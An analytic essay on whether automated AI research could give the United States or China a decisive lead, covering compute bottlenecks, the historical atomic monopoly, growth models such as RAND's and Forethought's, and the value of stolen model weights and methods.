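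In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that AI can already do all AI research. They estimate a chance of about 60 percent that this AI would make more progress in one year than would take three years at the recent pace. The estimate depends on the initial speed-up, how quickly discoveries get harder, and how far today's algorithms are from the physical limits of efficiency.

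### Why compute counts twice

A developer that relies on human researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by hiring more people. Once AI does the research, the size of the workforce also depends on how many chips the developer has.

Tadepalli's model can show how this changes the effect of a compute deficit. Suppose that AI can do a share *α* of research tasks, and that a developer's chips can do the work of *X* researchers for each human it employs. With his value for how poorly one task can replace another, the developer's total research, as a multiple of what its humans could do alone, is

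(*α*^1.64 × *X*^−0.64 + (1 − *α*)^1.64)^−1.56.

The table compares a leader with an *X* of 100 and a rival with an *X* of 10. Both have the same number of human researchers.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Leader's research | Rival's research | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5.5 | 4.3 | 1.3 times |
| 90 percent | 68 | 11 | 6.2 times |

When AI can do only half the tasks, both developers are mostly waiting for their human researchers, so the leader gets little from its extra chips. But when AI can do nine-tenths, the leader does six times as much research. A compute deficit that hardly matters when research is first being automated could therefore matter a lot later.

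The table counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers. They also need compute for experiments, and testing a new training method on a model nearly as large as the best ones can take up a large share of a developer's chips. Each chip can either run researchers or test their ideas, so a developer with few chips has to limit both.

### The dispute over experiments

Even if the number of AI researchers became almost unlimited, a shortage of compute for experiments might limit their progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this objection with a standard economic formula for combining labour and compute. With one plausible setting, an endless supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times faster than today, because they would still have the same chips for experiments.

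A ceiling like this would slow both countries but hurt China more. In the usual form of the formula, the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore reach only about three times the leader's present speed, however good its AI researchers were.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the extreme assumption that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve, apart from ideas getting harder to find. It does so because the assumption is plausible and simplifies the calculation, so its forecasts can't be evidence that the assumption is true.

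Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time, so if the two can easily replace each other, developers should have started using far more compute per researcher.

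They wanted to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a developer to use 2 percent more compute per researcher. Plenty of labour can make up for scarce compute when σ is above 1, but when it is below 1, the scarce input increasingly limits the whole project.

The first version of the model counted research compute in ordinary units and gave a σ of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. The second counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a developer could afford. These experiments had become more expensive even as compute got cheaper, because frontier models had grown so much. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was not statistically different from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

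The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every developer always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio they took from a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate has slightly better data behind it, but it changed when they added the size of training runs to the calculation, and it should not have.

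The first result would help China less than it might seem. If labour can replace experiments, a developer with many good human researchers can compete despite having few chips. But once AI supplies most of the labour, that developer is short of labour too, because AI also runs on chips.

### How much of a head start China would need

Suppose that research speed rises with compute to the power *p*. If the leader has *R* times the rival's compute and needs *T* years to reach some level of AI, the rival needs *T* × *R*^*p* years. To finish first, it has to start at least

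*T* × (*R*^*p* − 1)

years earlier. With a tenfold deficit, the rival is 2.5 times slower if *p* is 0.4 and 5 times slower if *p* is 0.7. If the leader needs one year, the rival therefore needs a head start of 1.5 to 4 years.

One published formula gives a value for *p*. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

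labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If both countries have equally many and equally good human researchers, only the second term differs and *p* is 0.45. If AI does all the work, a tenfold shortage of chips cuts both terms tenfold, so *p* is 1. Researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work, so *p* under full automation is probably lower, perhaps 0.7.

The table shows the head start for a leader that needs one year. The fivefold deficit is roughly China's at the end of 2025, counting smuggled and rented chips, and the fourfold deficit is roughly the gap between OpenAI and ByteDance.

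| *p* | Tenfold deficit | Fivefold deficit | Fourfold deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| 0.45 | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 0.7 | 4.0 years | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 9.0 years | 4.0 years | 3.0 years |

These figures assume that both sides start with the same algorithms, that neither copies the other, and that their compute stays fixed. They still hold if research speeds up as algorithms improve, because both sides speed up at the same stages of progress. If both countries' compute tripled every year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute that started at the same time would finish only 1.0 to 1.5 years after the leader. But starting early would help it less, because it would have less compute in the earlier years. It would need a head start of about four years if *p* is 0.4, and no head start would be long enough if *p* is 0.7.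 If the leader needed three months instead of a year, all the times in the table would be a quarter as long.

Copying would change the result more. If China could learn of every American discovery within six months, it would stay about six months behind regardless of the value of *p*, but it still wouldn't be first.

China's best public models are roughly two to eight months behind, so it would have to make up that delay before it could gain a head start. The compute gap between individual developers may also be growing. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled, and that Anthropic's was probably growing even faster.

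### What has happened at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. A METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, looking at data on unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

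The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

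Anthropic has told investors that it may soon cross its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Another explanation, from the LessWrong user nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using this method to train models to reason, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused that. Anthropic's models had no such jump until late 2025. The lower estimate of 1.4 gives this explanation some support, because a speed-up that shrinks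 when other developers are included may be partly catching up.

Davidson considers METR's finding good evidence against the strongest bottleneck views. If only experiments mattered, more AI labour would have made little difference, yet progress doubled. He still thinks it plausible that a shortage of compute will slow research later.

But this argument assumes that research compute did not start growing faster too. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that finding does not cover compute for experiments. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If Anthropic increased its researchers' compute in proportion to their productivity, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

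In the formula Tadepalli uses, labour alone would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the speed of research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier judged a fourfold gain at Anthropic very unlikely. Tadepalli's explanation is therefore credible, but he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not its records. If he is right, AI labour and compute grew together at Anthropic, which a developer short of chips would find hard to repeat.

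### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss, or prediction error, of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI code that the models had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it.

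Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the point when OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. That fall would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but would take about one year at the new rate.

OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, contributed to some of the insights about pre-training. In March, its agents could finish 23 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own, and in October they could finish 46 percent. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a rapid series of advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027.

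The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause of the break, because the loss began to fall quickly before most of that improvement in the agents. It fits gw's preferred explanation, a backlog of ordinary research and delayed scaling. OpenAI's president described Spud, the model released around the time of the break, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

The loss record also covers only part of AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capabilities (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training. The loss has also broken its earlier trend, while two general capability indexes have not (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). To explain this difference, METR's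 researchers suggest that models may vary in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

If larger training runs caused most of the break, OpenAI's compute was a direct advantage. If automated AI researchers caused it, they needed OpenAI's chips both to run and to test their ideas. China would have the most reason for encouragement if human insight caused it, because a rival can learn of a good idea or come up with it independently.

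### Comparing Chinese developers

METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss record both concern American companies. Whitfill and Wu included DeepSeek, but only for 2023 and 2024, and they assumed that AI contributed nothing to the research in those years.

Chinese developers can use AI in the same way. The public lag of two to eight months suggests that their researchers now have tools about as good as those the American public had in the spring to autumn of 2026. Those tools are probably further behind the unreleased models that Anthropic and OpenAI use internally, and Chinese developers can run fewer copies of their tools.

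Outsiders could compile a record of Chinese models' losses, similar to OpenAI's, by running tests like Magic's on successive open-weight models. They would need to correct for differences in tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces, because Mowshowitz warns that these differences make losses hard to compare between developers. A sharp fall in loss would show that Chinese pre-training was improving faster, but not whether AI had done the research.

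### When better ideas could beat more chips

A Chinese developer could lead with less compute if its AI researchers were better, not just more numerous. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and argues that no number of first-year computer science students could do the same research. If the rival's AI in the earlier example could do 90 percent of research tasks and the leader's could do only half, the rival would do twice as much research as the leader with a tenth of the compute. This is possible, but China currently has the weaker models.

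A developer could also get more from each experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, progress depends on how many frontier-sized experiments a developer can run or imitate with smaller ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predict what will work, a developer can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized test. A Chinese developer that could rely on tests a tenth as large as its American rivals' would make up for a tenfold shortage of experiment compute. Magic's success with small tests makes this plausible.

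The main obstacle is that some methods help only in large training runs, so small tests would miss them. Epoch AI calls the evidence for such a bottleneck suggestive but shaky, and thinks automated researchers might get around it.

Developers could help settle the matter by publishing results from a test that Davidson illustrates with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. The company then uses the new methods to train another model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient without extra compute, and most of the progress did not depend on scale. Davidson expects the real difference between the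 two measurements to be small, because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months, and compute grows too little in that time to distort the result much.

Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to disclose how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. If progress stayed fast while labour grew but compute for experiments did not, the case that progress depends more on ideas than on chips would be much stronger.

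The November 2026 US rule on rented compute may provide a natural experiment. If Moonshot loses its foreign chips and its training methods keep improving as fast as before, running experiments matters less than most American developers believe. A slowdown would be less informative, because American companies are also making distillation harder and either change could be the cause.

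## How long a lead must last to become decisive

A lead in AI is long enough to be decisive if the leader can turn its better AI into usable power, and use that power to secure lasting dominance, before its rivals catch up or stop it. As an inequality, this is

*L* > *C* + *A*,

where *L* is the lead time, *C* is the time it takes to convert better AI into power, and *A* is the time it takes to act. A leader that needs nine months to build its weapons and three months to use them needs a lead of more than a year.

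Conversion time (*C*) varies most. Software that breaks into computer networks is useful as soon as it works, so *C* might be a few weeks. A missile shield needs factories, rockets and thousands of launches, and even Pimpale expects the cheap military hardware such a shield depends on only by the mid-2030s. Acting might take an hour for a disarming strike, or years if the leader wants to get its way through a series of small demands.

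Rivals can shorten *L* by copying, which has taken them five to nine months for recent major advances. Once they notice what the leader is building, they can also lengthen *C* or *A*, for example by sabotaging its factories or hiding their own missiles.

The inequality is too strict when the only answer to a new weapon is the same weapon. Suppose both countries need two years to build it. A rival six months behind in AI will finish six months after the leader, and that gap would be the same for any building time, so the leader only needs *L* to be greater than *A*. But a rival with equally good AI would probably look for something cheaper, such as decoys to fool the leader's sensors, and might have it ready before the leader's weapon. Most real cases would fall somewhere between these two.

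### The four-year nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. For just over four years, only the United States had the most powerful weapon in the world, and it still did not dominate its main rival.

One reason is that it had very few bombs. The US Department of Energy has published the size of the stockpile in each year:

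| Year | Bombs | Total explosive power, megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |

In early 1947 the bombs were probably all still in parts. Delivering them was difficult too. The first delivery system was a B-29 propeller bomber carrying a single bomb (Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). By the late 1940s such bombers were slow compared with the new jet fighters. *Building a strategic air force* (Moody 1995), an official Air Force history, dates the decision to build a strong atomic strike force to the end of 1947, when more than half of the monopoly had passed. Tight budgets then held the force back until the Korean War.

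Even a successful attack might not have been enough. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues assessed the US war plan for the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1949. The plan called for atomic attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days, though the United States had until recently had fewer than 70 bombs. The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target, but still expected Soviet industry to lose only 30 to 40 percent of its capacity, and not permanently. It predicted that as many as 2.7 million people would die, but that the Soviet government would not surrender and most of the population would become more willing to fight. Soviet troops could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East until they began to run short of fuel.

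American leaders also chose not to pursue a decisive advantage. Dialogue Review describes serious discussion at the time about building up the arsenal, threatening a first strike and carrying it out if necessary. A commenter on *the abruptness of nuclear weapons* asks how much the United States lost by ignoring the mathematician John von Neumann, who suggested that it pursue such an advantage. Washington officials also didn't know how much time was left. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* explains that decisions about diplomacy, deployments and demobilisation depended on forecasts of when the Soviet bomb would arrive. A government that doesn't know *L* can't tell whether a three-year plan will finish in time.

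The American atomic monopoly is good evidence that a country can invent a weapon first and lose most of its lead before it has many to use. It is weaker evidence that a four-year lead is too short to be decisive. The US government didn't decide to build a serious atomic force until more than half of that time had passed, and its stockpile more than tripled in the final year. If the first Soviet test had come in 1952, the United States would have had nearly five times as many bombs as it did in 1949, with 12 times the explosive power. But the Soviet Union also needed years to build an arsenal after its first test, so the American lead in usable weapons lasted well beyond 1949 and still didn't bring dominance.

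A finished AI model would be quicker to put to use than nuclear weapons were, because a developer can copy it onto every suitable chip it has within hours, whereas each bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium. Factories would still have to make anything physical that the model designs.

### If progress were 10 to 100 times faster

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that faster progress would shorten the lead a country needs. He was answering people who expect AI to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with advances spread among so many developers that none could dominate.

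In the first of three steps, he claimed that a 30-year lead was once enough, because several times in the last 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. One iron-hulled steamship could have defeated whole fleets of earlier wooden ships, and the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten everyone in the world of 1910.

The second step is to divide the 30 years by how much faster progress becomes. If progress is 10 times faster, three years bring as much change as 30 years used to, so a country needs a lead of three years. If it is 100 times faster, the country needs a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months.

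In the third step, he argued that a developer could keep such a lead. Leads of this length are fairly common in technology, and a developer could keep its own discoveries secret while still using everyone else's published ones. Making research 10 times faster would not make leaks and spying 10 times faster, or make the pressure to sell discoveries build 10 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still took four years longer to build a bomb.

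Kokotajlo imagined a one-year lead that leaks had cut to six months, and compared this to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. On his assumptions, the equivalent should be 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo found a bigger mistake in the third step, where he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 100 ideas its rival lacks and the rival gains 50 a year, the leader is two years ahead. If research speeds up and the rival gains 500 a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader only ten weeks ahead. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 1,000 ideas.

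He compared the leader and its rival to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents the case where each developer relies only on its own discoveries. If most discoveries are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

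The value of a six-month lead depends on how much progress is public. If nearly all progress is public and it speeds up tenfold, the lead shrinks to about 18 days. The lead needed for dominance also shrinks tenfold, from 30 years to three, so the leader is no closer to dominance than before. If nothing is public, the lead stays at six months, which equals 5 to 50 years of progress at the old speed.

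China has much less compute than the United States, so the gap between them could grow. By the earlier calculation with *p* at 0.7, a fivefold deficit would make China finish 2.1 years after the United States if both started level and the United States needed one year. If China started six months late, it would finish about 2.6 years late. This is the most plausible way for a compute shortage to turn a lead of months into one of years, though it assumes that China copies nothing and that neither side adds chips.

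Kokotajlo kept part of his conclusion. He still thinks a decisive lead is probably more likely with AI than with earlier technologies, because leaks may not speed up as much as research does. He also thinks a single company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough of a lead. When a commenter suggested that power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he agreed that this might be a better model. On that view, the leader can gain power even if its lead in time stays at six months.

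### What a six-month lag is worth

Suppose that a rival follows exactly the same growth curve as the leader, *L* months later. If the leader's output doubles every *D* months, it is always

2^(*L*/*D*)

times the rival's. With a lag of six months, the ratio is 1.4 if output doubles every year and 64 if it doubles every month. The ratio stays the same for as long as the growth rate does.

Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises along with output. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve would reach infinity on a definite date. If the leader has time *T* left before that date, its output is proportional to 1/*T*. The rival has *T* + *L* left, so the leader's output is

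(*T* + *L*)/*T* = 1 + *L*/*T*

times the rival's.

| Time left on the leader's curve | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag | Time the leader's next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.25 times | 1 year |
| 6 months | 2 times | 3 months |
| 1 month | 7 times | 2 weeks |
| 1 week | 27 times | 3.5 days |

The lag is six months in every row. It hardly matters two years before the limit but matters a great deal in the last month.

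No real economy could follow this curve to the end. To reach the last row, a country would have to double its mines, power stations and factories in half a week, and machines take time to make other machines. At some point the doubling time would stop falling and growth would become exponential. The ratio of the leader's output to the rival's would then settle at 2^(*L*/*D*), where *D* is the shortest doubling time physically possible. With a six-month lead, the leader's output would be at most 1.4 times the rival's if *D* is a year, but could eventually be 64 times the rival's if *D* is a month.

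The energy available on Earth also limits growth. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use rose in step with output, 13 doublings would use up nearly all of that sunlight, which would take little more than a year at one doubling a month. The rival would catch up six months after the leader reached that limit. Even a 64-fold advantage would therefore be temporary unless the leader used it to stop the rival or to get resources from beyond the Earth.

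### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Forethought considers whether a country could become dominant through economic growth alone. Economies now double about every 30 years, and countries that grow at the same rate keep their relative size. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could invest its output in more of them, which would produce more output. Growth would then become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate would rise as the economy grew. The largest economy would grow fastest and could end up with over 99 percent of world output. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

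The first objection is that the United States has only about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and an eightfold rise in US output relative to everyone else's would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. China could also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required an enormous industrial build-out.

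On the hyperbolic curve, the time left is inversely proportional to output, so these shares can be converted into lead times. If a bloc with 51 percent of world output had 20 years left, a bloc with the other 49 percent would have 20.8, putting the larger bloc about ten months ahead. If the split were 70 to 30 and the larger bloc had the same 20 years left, it would be almost 27 years ahead. A bare majority therefore gives only a small lead, which a few leaked inventions could cancel.

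Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes machines and materials from many countries, and the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could replace ASML's machines. Forethought finds this unconvincing because if a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still produce most of the world's output. The leader could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms. If its economy doubled every few weeks, a temporary loss of output would matter little compared with permanent dominance.

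Forethought takes the third objection, copying, much more seriously. A follower can adopt inventions without having to make them, which is how Japan and China caught up so quickly in the twentieth century. To prevent this, a government would have to block foreign sales by its own companies, which would be competing fiercely for those sales. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI would therefore be most profitable if companies used it to show, for example, German workers how to build robots in German factories, but then Germany would have the robots. Forethought concludes that a country could outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies, extending today's chip controls, is most likely to make that effort.

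The last objection is that a winning coalition might worry about some of its members outgrowing the rest. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the other 25. Forethought answers that a shared ideology could hold a coalition together and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

A leader might also claim resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest of the solar system would have far more than everyone else. But if a country with 60 percent of the world's output could claim only about 60 percent of these resources, expanding into space would preserve its advantage, not increase it.

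The argument deliberately leaves out war. That is a large omission, because a nuclear-armed country that expected to fall to 1 percent of world output would have a strong reason to interfere while it could still make effective threats.

### When a small lead grows by itself

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a model of two economies to ask when an early lead grows and when it disappears. The model follows four gaps between a leader and a follower, which change as follows:

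- The gap in technology grows as the leader learns from using its AI. It also changes by itself. It shrinks if the follower can copy quickly, and it grows if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy.
- The gap in deployment, or how widely each economy uses AI, grows when the leader's technology improves and shrinks as the leader runs out of new uses. Growth slows when the leader lacks the hardware to run more AI.
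- The gap in hardware grows when the leader invests its extra income in chips and data centres, and otherwise shrinks over time.
- The gap in income depends on the gaps in technology and deployment, and on a gap in ordinary capital, which has a weight of 30 percent.

The leader starts with an advantage that lasts for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. What happens next depends on the feedback between the gaps. If hardware is plentiful and technology doesn't feed on itself, the lead grows when

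learning from deployment × deployment gained from better technology > rate at which the technology gap closes × rate at which the deployment gap closes.

In one of Sytsma's examples, both terms on the left are 0.9 and both on the right are 0.2. The left product is larger, 0.81 to 0.04, so the lead grows. In another example, the left product is smaller, 0.005 to 0.0625, so the lead disappears.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, picking each value at random from a wide range. An AI worker could be 1 to 16 times as productive as a human, the two feedback terms on the left could be anything from 0 to 1, and the economies could spend 0.3 to 10 percent of their income on AI hardware. Sytsma acknowledges that several of these ranges are speculative. The table shows the results after 20 years, with ranges that cover both fast and slow investment.

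| Length of head start | Gap closes | Gap grows but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 34–38% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 27–33% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 23–34% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 16–21% | 58–62% |

Making the head start eight times as long raises the chance of a 100-fold gap only from about 42 to 60 percent, and it hardly changes the chance that the gap closes. In the runs where the gap grew but did not reach 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher after 20 years.

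The chance of a 100-fold gap depends much more on whether advances in technology speed up further advances. Sytsma let the strength of this effect range from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Of those, 1,942 (78 percent) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5 percent) of the other 1,500. The overall result of roughly half therefore mostly reflects how many runs included self-improving AI that rivals could not fully copy.

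The upper limit of 0.5 is also an assumption. Sytsma assumed that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed after rivals copy its work. If rivals could copy almost everything within a few months, the share the leader keeps would be close to zero.

Even a growing lead takes years to become overwhelming. In an essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap when AI improves itself, though some runs took only three. Without self-improvement, the median is about 14.5 years.

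In almost all of those slower cases, the leader invested its AI income in hardware, which improved its AI and brought in more income. Sytsma suggests that China, which is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale, might gain an advantage this way even without the best models. But China would also need chips, not just buildings and electricity, so for now the United States benefits more from this mechanism.

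Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, which Sytsma calls full-stack denial, slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware. A medium-strength version prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 percent of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6 percent of the runs with it. A strong version raised those figures to 93 percent and 12 percent. A milder policy, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented the gap in 19 percent of the runs without self-improving AI and less than 1 percent of the runs with it, even at full strength.

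Acting earlier helped the follower, often more than acting more forcefully. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps in runs with self-improving AI if the follower began early enough, but that share fell quickly as the follower delayed. If China took the lead, the United States could extend its export controls, but China would have fewer ways to slow a US lead.

A 100-fold income gap would not amount to domination, as the example of North Korea suggests, and Sytsma doesn't claim it would. A leader that rich could afford a huge arsenal but would still have to build it and overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent.

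### Today's gap against the leads required

| View | What the leader needs |
|---|---|
| Nuclear monopoly | More than four years, at the pace the United States chose |
| Kokotajlo's original argument | Between four months and three years, kept up after progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster |
| Growth curves | 6.6 doublings for a 100-fold advantage |
| Forethought | More than half of world output, and tight control over its technology |
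| Sytsma | As little as three months if AI improves itself and rivals can't fully copy it, then usually a decade or more for the gap to widen |
| Missile shield against a nuclear power | Probably years |

China's best public models are roughly two to eight months behind the best American ones. Most of that range is long enough to be decisive in the fastest case in Kokotajlo's original argument, but his correction makes this much less reassuring for the United States. The gap reflects today's pace of progress, and if most discoveries keep spreading, it will shrink as progress accelerates.

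A two-month lead would give a 100-fold advantage in output only if output doubled about every nine days. For an eight-month lead, it would have to double about every 37 days. AI software might improve that fast for a while. Expanding factory output that fast would be much harder, and the military routes to dominance need factories.

Unreleased models may add several months to the American lead, but it is still much shorter than the time needed to build a missile shield. A Chinese lead of similar length would also be too short. Cyberattack is the route to a decisive advantage most likely to fit into a lead of months, though an attacker might need much of that time to get into a nuclear-armed state's command networks.

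## What stealing the leading model would give

If China stole the best American model, it could soon match that model's quality, but it would have only its own chips to run it on. Theft would spare Chinese developers the wait for a model's release and the months of training that now hold them back. How much the theft would help depends on whether China took the weights, the training methods, or plans and data.

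### Weights, methods, plans and data

Stolen weights are useful immediately. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that whoever holds them can run and fine-tune the model without doing any of the original research. Stealing them would also save a lot of time for a country short of chips, because a training run ten times the size of Kimi K3's could take more than a year on Huawei's chips. China would only have to get the finished model working on its own hardware.

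Stolen weights lose their value once China could have had an equally good model without them. Its public models are two to eight months behind, so stealing a model on the day of its release would save about that long, and stealing an unreleased one would save more. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model it did not intend to release, so the best target may be one the public has never used.

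Stolen methods don't give China a working model, but they can improve every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had learned this method before publication could have made all its later models much more useful, though it would still have needed compute, data and good engineers. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, Russian spies routinely steal American methods, but Russia gains little from them because, unlike China, it has no notable AI project of its own.

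If methods improve threefold a year, the earlier formula implies that stealing a secret method that doubles the leader's efficiency would save a rival about seven and a half months. The rest of the rival's delay comes from its shortage of chips, and stolen methods don't shorten that part because the leader has them too.

A method stops being an advantage when something better replaces it or rivals discover it themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this can take from weeks to years.

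Plans are worth less, but they can help a rival developer avoid experiments that fail. Forethought notes that OpenAI's announcement of o1, with its chart of performance against the compute used to answer, made it much easier for others to build similar models. A spy could have passed on the same hint months earlier. A government can also learn from plans how far behind it is and when the next model worth stealing will be ready. Most of this value disappears once the leading developer announces the product.

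Training data could be worth more than plans, since better data improved efficiency more than better models did in Patel and Han's experiments. But there is much more of it to steal. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which would take up roughly 130 terabytes as plain text. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, assumes about 2 terabytes for a frontier model's weights and only 10 kilobytes, a few pages of text, for a month's most important research secrets.

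That difference in size makes methods the hardest of these to protect. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are also in documents, messages and researchers' heads. Experts at a RAND workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through casual conversation at a party.

### How well developers protect their models

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) sets out the usual scale for security. Each of its five levels is named for the strongest kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop. The table is based on Dean's summary.

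| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget, up to | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | Professional hackers without a specific target | $10,000 | Weeks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Intelligence agencies on ordinary operations | $10 million | A year |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | $1 billion | Several years |

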